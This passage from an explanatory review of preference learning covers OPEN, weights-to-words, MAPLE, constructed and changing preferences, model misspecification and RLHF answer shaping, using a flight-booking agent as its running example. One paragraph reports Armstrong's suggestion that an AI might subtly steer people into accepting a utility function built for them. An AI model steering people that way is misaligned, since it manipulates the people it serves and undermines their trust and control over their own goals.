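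But a ranking loses information even when it is accurate. Suppose a reader's weights are 2 for politics, 0.3 for science, 0.2 for food and −2 for sport. Her correct ranking is politics, science, food, sport, which gives evenly spaced weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Under her true weights, an article about politics scores 2 and one about science and food scores 0.5. Under the weights from her ranking, the second article scores higher, by 5 to 4. Sport also gets a positive weight, although she dislikes it.

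The study contains some evidence of this loss. When the researchers reduced OPEN's own learned weights to a ranking, its predictions got worse as well. So participants may have known well what they liked but had no way to say how much they liked it.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) found better self-knowledge in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. In five studies, people chose between options that differed in several ways, then reported how they thought they had decided. When compared with computer models of their choices, these reports were often highly accurate, more so than a group of decision scientists had predicted, although some people were much more accurate than others. An agent could therefore reasonably ask a traveller how much extra she would pay for JetBlue, then check her answer against her bookings.

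Language models may have more trouble than people giving exact weights. Eichelbeck and colleagues had a language model interview simulated tenants and summarise what mattered to them. In one version, the model stated the weights directly. In another, it only ranked the features, and the system drew random weights from bell curves that were wider for higher-ranked features, much as OPEN does. In both versions, the system used the weights to generate five made-up choices as a starting point, then asked the tenant 25 real questions.

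| Starting weights | Pairs of flats in the right order after 25 questions |
|---|---|
| Stated by the language model | 48.8% |
| Drawn at random using its ranking | 61.3% |
| One fixed set for everyone | 60.5% |

The stated weights were so misleading that accuracy was still no better than guessing after 25 answers. Eichelbeck and colleagues suggest that the model was overconfident. The result is much weaker evidence for the ranking, which did about as well as giving every tenant the same starting weights. As published, the formula centres every random weight on zero, so a tenant drawn from it is as likely to enjoy high rent as to avoid it. The system can't learn much about a real person from five choices invented from such weights. A language model played all the tenants in this comparison, using four descriptions of typical renters.

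### Finding named directions in an embedding

OPEN needs a language model to rate every article on every topic. Weights-to-words instead finds a direction for each feature in the embeddings of the options' text, so it can name directions even though the individual numbers in an embedding have no meaning.

The method needs a collection of options but no record of anyone's choices. For films, the researchers used 100 titles with short plot summaries. For each of 100 pairs of films, a language model listed five reasons why someone might choose each film over the other. This gave about a thousand reasons, such as a taste for slow-building tension. The model merged these into about 50 themes, then condensed the themes into named features that an option can have more or less of. There were ten features for films, including humour, suspense, emotional depth and visual spectacle.

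Next, the language model judged pairs of films on each feature, for instance which was funnier. It judged every pair twice, once in each order, and the researchers kept only the judgements that agreed. A Bradley–Terry model turned the results into a score for each film, treating "funnier than" like "preferred to". A regression then found the direction in the embedding along which those scores rise.

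A new film's humour value is just the dot product of its embedding and the humour direction. Suppose embeddings had two numbers instead of 4,096, and the direction were (0.6, 0.8). A film with embedding (1, 2) would have a humour value of 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, and a film with embedding (2, 0) would have a value of 1.2.

The ten named directions captured only about 15% of the variation between the embeddings of films and between those of the moral dilemmas that the researchers also studied. The researchers compared the named directions with the ten unnamed ones that capture the most variation, which they found by principal component analysis. The named directions predicted people's choices better on dilemmas and about equally well on films, so in these two domains, at least, using readable features did not reduce accuracy.

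The researchers also applied the method to wines and chatbot answers, but did not test those features on people. The fifteen features for chatbot answers overlapped heavily. For example, they included both "actionability" and "practicality".

### Turning an edit into a prior

In the experiments, each person made 20 choices. For films, they answered "Which movie would you rather watch right now?", and for dilemmas, they chose which action was more ethical or understandable. One group only made choices. After each choice, the other two groups also saw a panel of statements about the three features on which the options differed most.

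The wording came from a five-level scale, which for films was "prefer to skip", "aren't into", "are indifferent to", "like" and "love". The system preselected a level based on how much more or less of the feature the chosen film had. For example, someone who picked a much funnier film would read that she loves humour. The second group could affirm or remove each statement, and the third could change its level.

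Each level stands for a number. Suppose the five levels are worth −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and humour appears on the panel four times. The traveller picks the funnier film three times and gets "love", "like" and "like". The fourth time, she picks a serious film because of an actor, and the panel says that she isn't into humour. The system averages the four numbers:

| What she does with the fourth statement | Average for humour |
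|---|---|
| Affirms it | (2 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.75 |
| Removes it | (2 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 1.00 |
| Changes it to "like" | (2 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.25 |

The averages for all the features form a prior. The system rescales this prior to the same overall size as the weights it would have learned from her choices alone, then refits the weights with a penalty for moving away from the prior. A single setting controls the strength of the penalty, and so how much her edits count relative to her choices.

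Two details of this procedure limit what a person can express by editing. The system treats a removed statement as indifference, so if someone removes "you love action" because she hates action, it records a zero instead of a negative number. It also gives a level she left alone as much influence as one she deliberately changed, although she may have left it because it was already selected and she had 59 others to get through. A speaker model for edits would give the deliberate change more influence.

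### What the names and the edits added

The dilemma experiment had 450 participants and the film experiment had 449, with about 150 in each group. The researchers repeatedly left out one of a person's choices, fitted the weights to the rest and predicted the missing one. The figures are percentage-point changes in accuracy.

| Comparison | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named directions instead of random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
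| Affirming or removing statements, added to named directions | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Choosing a level, added to named directions | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The first row is the most solid result, since it held in both experiments and, for dilemmas, depended little on tuning. But random directions are easy to beat because they barely improved with additional choices. The comparison with the best unnamed directions better shows how much the names help.

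The gains from edits are smaller and less reliable. The researchers calculated them after using other participants' data to choose the strength of the penalty. With the settings used during the study, affirming or removing added 1.8 points on dilemmas, and choosing a level added 1.1, which wasn't significant. On films, neither kind of edit made a significant difference. The researchers recommend a pilot with about 50 people before using the method on a new subject, and these results suggest that skipping it could lose most of the benefit.

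Edits helped most after only a few choices, and their advantage shrank as choices accumulated. They are therefore most useful to an agent with a new customer, because a regular customer's bookings would eventually supply much of the same information.

Some of the gain may come from simply having a prior, rather than from what people said. In the humour example, the first average, 0.75, depends only on which films the traveller picked, because she accepted every statement. A prior built from such averages could steady the weights when there are only 20 choices to learn from. The experiments compared using people's edits with having no prior. To measure what people contributed, the researchers would also need a version that builds the prior from the preselected levels and ignores the clicks on the panel.

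### Profiles that people liked but that predicted no better

After the 20 choices, people in the editing groups saw two profiles of themselves, one from the model that used their edits and one from the model that didn't. Each was a bar chart of the features they supposedly valued most and least. They used a six-point scale to say which was more accurate.

People in all four groups preferred the profile that used their edits. The preference was about twice as strong for films as for dilemmas, averaging 1.07 points versus 0.47 in the groups that affirmed or removed statements, and 1.37 versus 0.64 in the groups that chose levels. Yet the edits hadn't improved predictions for the film group that affirmed or removed statements. Tuning doesn't explain this mismatch, because the settings that produced the profiles people saw changed accuracy by only 0.1 points.

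A likely reason is that the profile repeated what people had just agreed to. Someone who has affirmed "you love suspense" six times will recognise herself in a chart with suspense at the top, whether or not suspense predicts what she watches. It is also possible that the profile was right and the test was too narrow. The experiment asked what she would watch "right now", and a person who loves historical films can still want a comedy that evening. In that case, a better description of her lasting tastes wouldn't improve predictions of those choices.

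The film group that affirmed or removed statements also gave higher ratings to a prediction from the model with edits. This is only weak support, because each person rated just one prediction from each model, on different pairs of films, and saw the predicted choice before rating its accuracy. Having people choose between the films before they saw the prediction would have been more convincing.

A customer's approval of her profile doesn't show that a booking agent will book what she wants. Some readers similarly thought GPT-4's questions had covered their interests until they saw real articles. To check a profile, a company should compare its predictions with choices the customer makes without seeing those predictions.

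Approval and accuracy can still improve together. The film group that chose levels showed the strongest preference for the edited profile, and the profile's predictions also improved. Being able to write "indifferent" or "aren't into" may have let those participants correct mistakes that the other group could only delete. The dilemma experiment doesn't support this explanation, though, because the simpler form of editing produced the larger gain there.

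### Answers in the person's own words

OPEN uses language only as an interface, because replacing its questions with pictures would leave its update unchanged, provided people clicked on the same options. The edits in weights-to-words are closer to evidence, because choosing "like" gives the system information about humour that the choice of film didn't. But the person picks the word from a menu, so the system never has to interpret a sentence, and she can't say that she likes comedies only when watching with her children.

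In one condition of the OPEN study, GPT-4 asked open questions and people typed their answers. GPT-4 predicted people's choices far better from these answers than from clicks on either kind of comparison, but not as well as OPEN's formula did from clicks. The typed answers evidently contained a lot that the comparisons missed, but the formula had no way to use them. The researchers suggest combining open questions with explicit weights, which they hadn't tried.

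MAPLE, the system of Mahmud and colleagues, combines named weights with a language model. The model receives the person's instruction, a list of named concepts and some examples of instructions paired with weights, and proposes a weight for each concept. Repeating this produces a set of possible weights before the person has compared anything. Her later remarks and choices narrow the set.

This makes the agent's uncertainty, as well as its estimates, depend on the language model. Suppose a traveller writes "I usually fly JetBlue" and the model proposes a weight close to +2 every time. Because the proposals agree, the expected information gain of asking about JetBlue is almost zero. An agent that chooses questions by that measure won't ask, even though the traveller may fly JetBlue only because her employer books it. An agent that converts remarks into weights would probably need to widen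 the model's estimates, as Arcanjo and colleagues did, before relying on them to choose questions.

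## When a person's wants do not fit the model

Widening an agent's estimates helps only if the right weights are among its candidates. Some of what people want may have no right weights. People form preferences while they answer a question, change them later, and sometimes can't compare two things they value on a single scale.

### Preferences formed by the question

A weight on JetBlue implies that the traveller already liked the airline before the agent asked. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, gather evidence from psychology and economics against this assumption. Kahneman and Tversky found that people judged a medical treatment more favourably when told its survival rate than when told its death rate, although both described the same odds. Other studies found that people express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or price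 them. Many decision researchers conclude that people construct preferences when they need them, partly from whatever the question brings to mind.

Suppose the traveller's choices between flights imply that JetBlue is worth $200 to her, but she says $80 when the agent asks for a figure. She may have been honestly answering a different question each time, so the agent can't assume that one figure is true and the other is an error.

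Answering a question can also change what she wants. After a choice, people often value the option they took more and the one they rejected less, and Kanwal and Tran report that this happens mostly when the initial preference was weak or uncertain. This can be a problem for an agent that picks questions by expected information gain, because it may ask about things she has no view on yet, and her first answer could then create the preference that her later answers confirm.

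Still, some of a person's preferences carry over from one set of choices to another. OPEN's weights came from clicks on invented articles, and they helped to predict choices between real ones. They wouldn't have if people made up their preferences afresh each time.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls "preference" a thin concept because it records that one option is better than another but not why. To predict what someone would endorse in a new situation, an agent needs to know the reasons behind their preference. Named features can supply some of these reasons, since a weight on quiet may explain why someone chose a hotel. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that a list of observable features can capture every concept people use. For example, whether an action is helpful depends on the goals of the person it is meant to help, so an agent has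 to infer those goals before it can score the action.

A transcript is better than weights for recording constructed preferences, because a later reader can see that the traveller said $80 when asked for a price. A short text profile usually omits the question and presents the answer as a fact about her. A preference vector learned from clicks includes any effect of the framing, and nobody can see how large that effect was.

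### Preferences that change

On Sunday, the traveller asks for Friday's 6 a.m. flight because it saves her $100. On Thursday night, she would pay $100 to leave at 10 a.m. instead, though she has learned nothing new about either flight. Kanwal and Tran call this pattern present bias, in which people plan to wait for a larger reward while both rewards are distant, then prefer the smaller, earlier one as it approaches. Hunger, scarcity and age also change what people want.

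The usual reply is to let the weights depend on time or context. Economists have models in which hunger or emotion changes the value of an option, and others in which the parameters jump between sets of values. A booking agent could more simply give old evidence less influence. If evidence loses a tenth of its influence every month, a choice from a year ago counts 28% as much as a new one. But the agent then forgets lasting preferences as quickly as outdated ones. Separate weights for each context avoid this, but with eight features and four contexts the agent has to learn 32 weights, and it has only about a quarter of the choices to learn each set from. Someone also has to decide what the contexts are.

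Even if the agent predicts both the request on Sunday and the change of mind on Thursday, it still doesn't know which flight to book. Both preferences are real, and a more accurate model of them wouldn't determine which one should count.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant rather than take a person's preferences as its target. A good human assistant might book a traveller the early flight and mention that she regretted the last one. This seems sensible, but the assistant still needs a record of what she tends to want, because the standards only govern how it uses that record.

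The agent may also cause some of the changes in a person's preferences. If it mostly shows JetBlue flights because she seems to like them, she may come to like them more. Kanwal and Tran therefore want designers to govern how a system influences people's preferences over time, so that people would endorse the changes on reflection. Time-dependent weights can track a change in her tastes, but they don't show whether she would endorse it.

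A more modest defence treats the weights as only a working summary of how she chooses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept much of this. They regard utility functions as approximations at best, but value their compactness, since a long list of comparisons would give little guidance on new options. They also consider reward learning suitable for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another. Booking flights is mostly such a task. But an agent that treats the weights as a summary still needs a way to tell when they no longer apply.

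A text profile can record both "asked for the early flight" and "hated the early flight", with dates, but the language model must still choose between them. A single weight would average the two, and a single preference vector does not show the conflict at all. Hao and colleagues' separate short-term vector can register a recent change, but it can't determine which preference should take priority.

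### Values that resist a common scale

Suppose the traveller can fly home in time for her mother's birthday, or take a train that arrives a day late but spares her a flight she thinks is wrong because it harms the climate. She can't say that either is better. If they were equally good, a $10 discount on the train would make her prefer it, but even with the discount she can't choose.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap, in which someone prefers neither option and doesn't find them equal either. They cite experiments showing that people have such incomplete preferences. A weighted sum can't represent a gap. If it scores the two journeys equally, the discount puts the train ahead, and an agent that picks the higher score books the train. A gap also differs from a requirement, because a traveller who insists on step-free access knows which hotel she wants, whatever the discount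 on the other.

One alternative is to give each option a range of values instead of a single score. For example, the agent could value avoiding the flight at $50 to $600 and being there for the birthday at $300. If the fares are equal, the flight is better at the low end of the range and the train is better at the high end, so the agent leaves the decision to her. If the train cost $400 more, the flight would be better across the whole range and the agent could book it.

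More questions may not narrow this range, because she may have no exact figure in mind. An agent that mistakes this for ordinary uncertainty about a figure she does have will keep asking.

She may choose between the plane and the train only because she has to, so her choice may not reveal a ranking. If she takes the train and the agent converts that choice into a weight, it may book the train for every future birthday.

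Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling such decisions in stages. A person first rates the options by each of her values, then tries to put those ratings on a common scale, leaving gaps where she can't, and finally decides. A text profile can record that she is torn, which is an advantage over a single score. But if the agent has to book without asking, the language model makes the trade-off for her. A preference vector reduces each option to one score, so it always produces a ranking, even where she has none.

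### Building a function from partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, accepts that people's preferences are incomplete, changeable and sometimes contradictory. He proposes building a utility function from them anyway, because he expects it to be more stable than other ways of representing goals and easier to apply in new situations.

Armstrong doesn't think behaviour alone provides enough information to work out a person's preferences. His 2018 work with Mindermann, cited by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, found that even a bias towards simple explanations can't rule out that a person is acting to frustrate her own preferences. Armstrong therefore starts from people's mental models. A partial preference compares two situations that differ in one respect, as the person imagines them at that moment. When a traveller thinks "I'd rather have the window seat", she imagines two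 flights that are otherwise the same. Her preference doesn't cover a window seat next to a screaming child, because she didn't imagine a child.

The procedure would collect such comparisons, and how strongly she feels about each, by asking short hypothetical questions chosen to influence her as little as possible. It would count answers less if they concern situations far outside her experience. It would then group similar preferences, extend each group to situations she hadn't considered, put them on a common scale and add them up. Finally, it would adjust the result using her preferences about her own preferences. For example, if tight connections have a weight of −2 but she wishes she worried about them less, the procedure might change that weight to −1.

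Armstrong describes the person at one moment to limit the problem of preferences changing over time, and keeps the questions short to limit how much they create new preferences. He handles conflicts by adding up the weighted preferences, because he thinks complete opposition is rare and a compromise usually exists. That is plausible for many conflicts, but adding preferences requires a common scale, which someone with a preferential gap lacks.

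One critic of the proposal objected that standard machine learning can't extend a preference such as valuing positive conscious experience, since nobody knows how to tell which physical systems have such experiences. Armstrong agreed that machine learning can't yet do this, but assigned the problem to an earlier step, which works out what a person's concepts refer to. The problem remains unsolved at that step. A booking agent faces a small version of it when deciding which hotels count as "cosy".

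Another critic pointed out that once the designers have chosen a procedure and a model of the person, there are no other "actual preferences" to check the result against. Armstrong replied that this is why he speaks of synthesising the function instead of learning it. For a booking agent, held-out accuracy can show whether the function predicts her choices, but not whether it resolved her contradictions in the right way.

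A longer critique argues that the plan relies too heavily on parts designed by hand. In image recognition, large models with plenty of computing power outperformed systems built on hand-designed features, and the same might happen here, which favours language models and learned vectors over named parameters. But the critic also doubts that training a model to predict people would be enough, because the model could describe people in terms quite different from those in which they hold their values.

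Armstrong suggested that an AI might subtly steer a person towards accepting the constructed function, since people tend to reject a machine's account of what they want. A reader asked why people shouldn't be free to change the function themselves, and warned that they would lose trust if they discovered the steering. For a booking agent, letting users change the function is better, and named weights make this practical because users can see what they are changing.

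### Confidence in the wrong weights

A model that doesn't fit the person can still produce a confident posterior. Suppose the traveller always flies JetBlue for work and Delta with her children. Her agent ignores the purpose of the trip and considers only two weights for JetBlue, +1 and −1. Over 40 trips with equal fares, she flies JetBlue 22 times and Delta 18.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, each JetBlue choice multiplies the odds that her weight is +1 by e, and each Delta choice divides them by e. The four extra JetBlue trips bring the odds to e⁴, or about 55 to 1, so the agent assigns a 98% probability to her liking JetBlue. But someone with that weight would fly JetBlue on about 29 of the 40 trips, and would have only about a 1% chance of flying it on 22 or fewer. The agent still assigns +1 a high probability because the other candidate weight, −1, fits her choices even worse.

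*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* and its successor, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, estimate how well the model explains the person's behaviour. The method fixes the overall size of the weights and infers a separate number, β, for how closely her behaviour follows them. At β = 0, the agent treats her choices as random, whatever the weights.

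The table applies this idea to the airline example. In the second row, β can be 0 or 1, and all four combinations of β and the JetBlue weight start out equally likely.

| Agent | Probability that she likes JetBlue, after 22 JetBlue trips of 40 | After 30 of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes β = 1 | 0.98 | Over 0.99 |
| Infers β | 0.51 | 0.99 |

After 22 JetBlue trips, the second agent gives β = 0 a probability of 0.97, so it infers that its model explains little and learns almost nothing about her taste in airlines. After 30, it gives β = 1 a probability of 0.99 and learns nearly as much as the first agent.

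In tests of the method, a robot arm moved a cup using three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people demonstrated how to avoid the laptop, the robot found the right weights with high confidence. When a simulated demonstration showed how to stay away from a person's body, which the robot had no feature for, its probabilities spread almost evenly over the weights at the lowest values of β.

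For a physical correction, the robot compares the person's push with the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. Its estimate is

β = k / (2λ × (‖push‖² − ‖smallest push‖²))

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the cost of effort. Suppose someone pushes with a strength of 2. If a push of 1.9 would have had the same effect on the cup's distance from the table, the difference in squares is 0.39, and the table probably explains the push. If 0.5 would have been enough, the difference is 3.75 and β is about a tenth as large. She was probably trying to change something else, such as the tilt of the cup.

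The robot then scales its update by the probability that its features explain the correction. In an example where someone kept trying to hold the cup upright, a robot with a fixed β learned a false preference about the table and its movements oscillated. The robot that estimated β largely avoided this, but it didn't learn to keep the cup upright, because it had no feature for tilt.

### Discount, ask, defer or add a feature

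The researchers suggest different responses to low confidence in different settings. A robot working jointly with someone could stop and ask what she means, while one helping at close quarters could dismiss a correction it can't explain and carry on. Dismissing unexplained corrections would be a poor rule for a booking agent. If the traveller says "Delta this time" and the agent can't explain why, it should still book Delta, but it can leave her weights unchanged.

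The agent can't tell from low confidence which feature is missing, but it may be able to tell from what she says. If she says "Delta this time, I've got the kids with me", the agent has a good candidate after one sentence, while her choices alone gave only a warning after 40 trips. But if the agent adds a feature after every odd remark, it may fit the latest few trips too closely. Before adding the interaction, it could ask whether she always prefers Delta when she travels with the children.

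Checking confidence doesn't catch every misspecified model. In the quiet-hotel example, a wrong candidate explained the traveller's choices well, so an agent that estimated β would have little reason for doubt. The researchers acknowledge this limit and expect it to matter more as models become more expressive, because a larger set of candidates can explain almost any single input. More varied choices, such as one between two quiet hotels at different prices, can expose the error.

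Text profiles and preference vectors are prone to the same failure. A language model can find a plausible explanation for almost any set of remarks, and the single probability it gives doesn't show whether that explanation fits. A vector with more coordinates can reproduce more past choices without capturing the reason for them. Both can represent distinctions that nobody listed in advance, so they may avoid some errors, but an agent still has to test their predictions on new kinds of choices.

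### Changing the answers instead of the model

Designers can also try to make people's answers fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains systems on people's judgements. Participants learned a game in which a van gains and loses points as it crosses a grid, then compared pairs of short paths.

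The researchers steered people towards one of two rules for choosing between paths. Partial return favours the path that scores more points, while regret favours the path whose moves come closest to the best possible play. If one van picks up a coin while driving away from its destination, and another scores less but ends up beside the destination, partial return favours the first van's path and regret favours the second's.

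The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the target rule, first for the control group and then for the group the researchers had tried to influence.

| Intervention | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Show the relevant figure for each path | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Train people to use the rule | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Train them, then switch to a different game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
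| Reword the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing the figures worked well, but this is only a proof of concept because a real system doesn't have the person's preference function in advance. The training results are more practical, though each group had only ten people. Training in regret didn't carry over to the second game, perhaps because the rule takes more effort to calculate. The rewording replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about either immediate outcomes or good decision-making, and was tested on nine people per group. Only the question about outcomes had a significant effect.

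In most comparisons, preference functions learned from the influenced answers led to near-optimal play more often. Training people to use partial return led to near-optimal play less often, even though it made their answers fit that rule much better. Making people's answers fit a model better therefore doesn't guarantee better learning.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they change how people express their preferences, not the underlying preferences. Their experiments can't establish this for a person's own tastes, because everyone received the same table of points and the researchers judged the results against it. A traveller choosing a flight has no such table. Training her to compare flights only on fare and stops would make her answers more consistent, but it could remove the evidence that she cares about legroom.

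The participants' own ratings give some reason for concern. In the first training experiment, people rated how often they agreed with the rule they were taught, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 4.2 for partial return and 6.3 for regret. Yet training increased conformity by 22 percentage points for partial return and by only 7 for regret. The people trained to use partial return had evidently learned to apply a rule that they didn't always accept. During the main task, they were asked which path had the highest "score so far", which is a matter of calculation more than preference.

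Some changes to a question avoid this problem. Asking the traveller to compare flights "for a trip with your children" clarifies the situation without telling her what to value. This wording would have helped the agent that confused her work trips with her family trips. Telling her to ignore the airline, however, would impose the model's assumptions on her answers.

Once a person has learned to give answers that fit the model, switching to a text profile or a preference vector wouldn't undo the effects of that training, since both would learn from the same altered answers. Estimating β wouldn't reveal them either, because β would rise and the agent would no longer have a sign that the model leaves out something she cares about.
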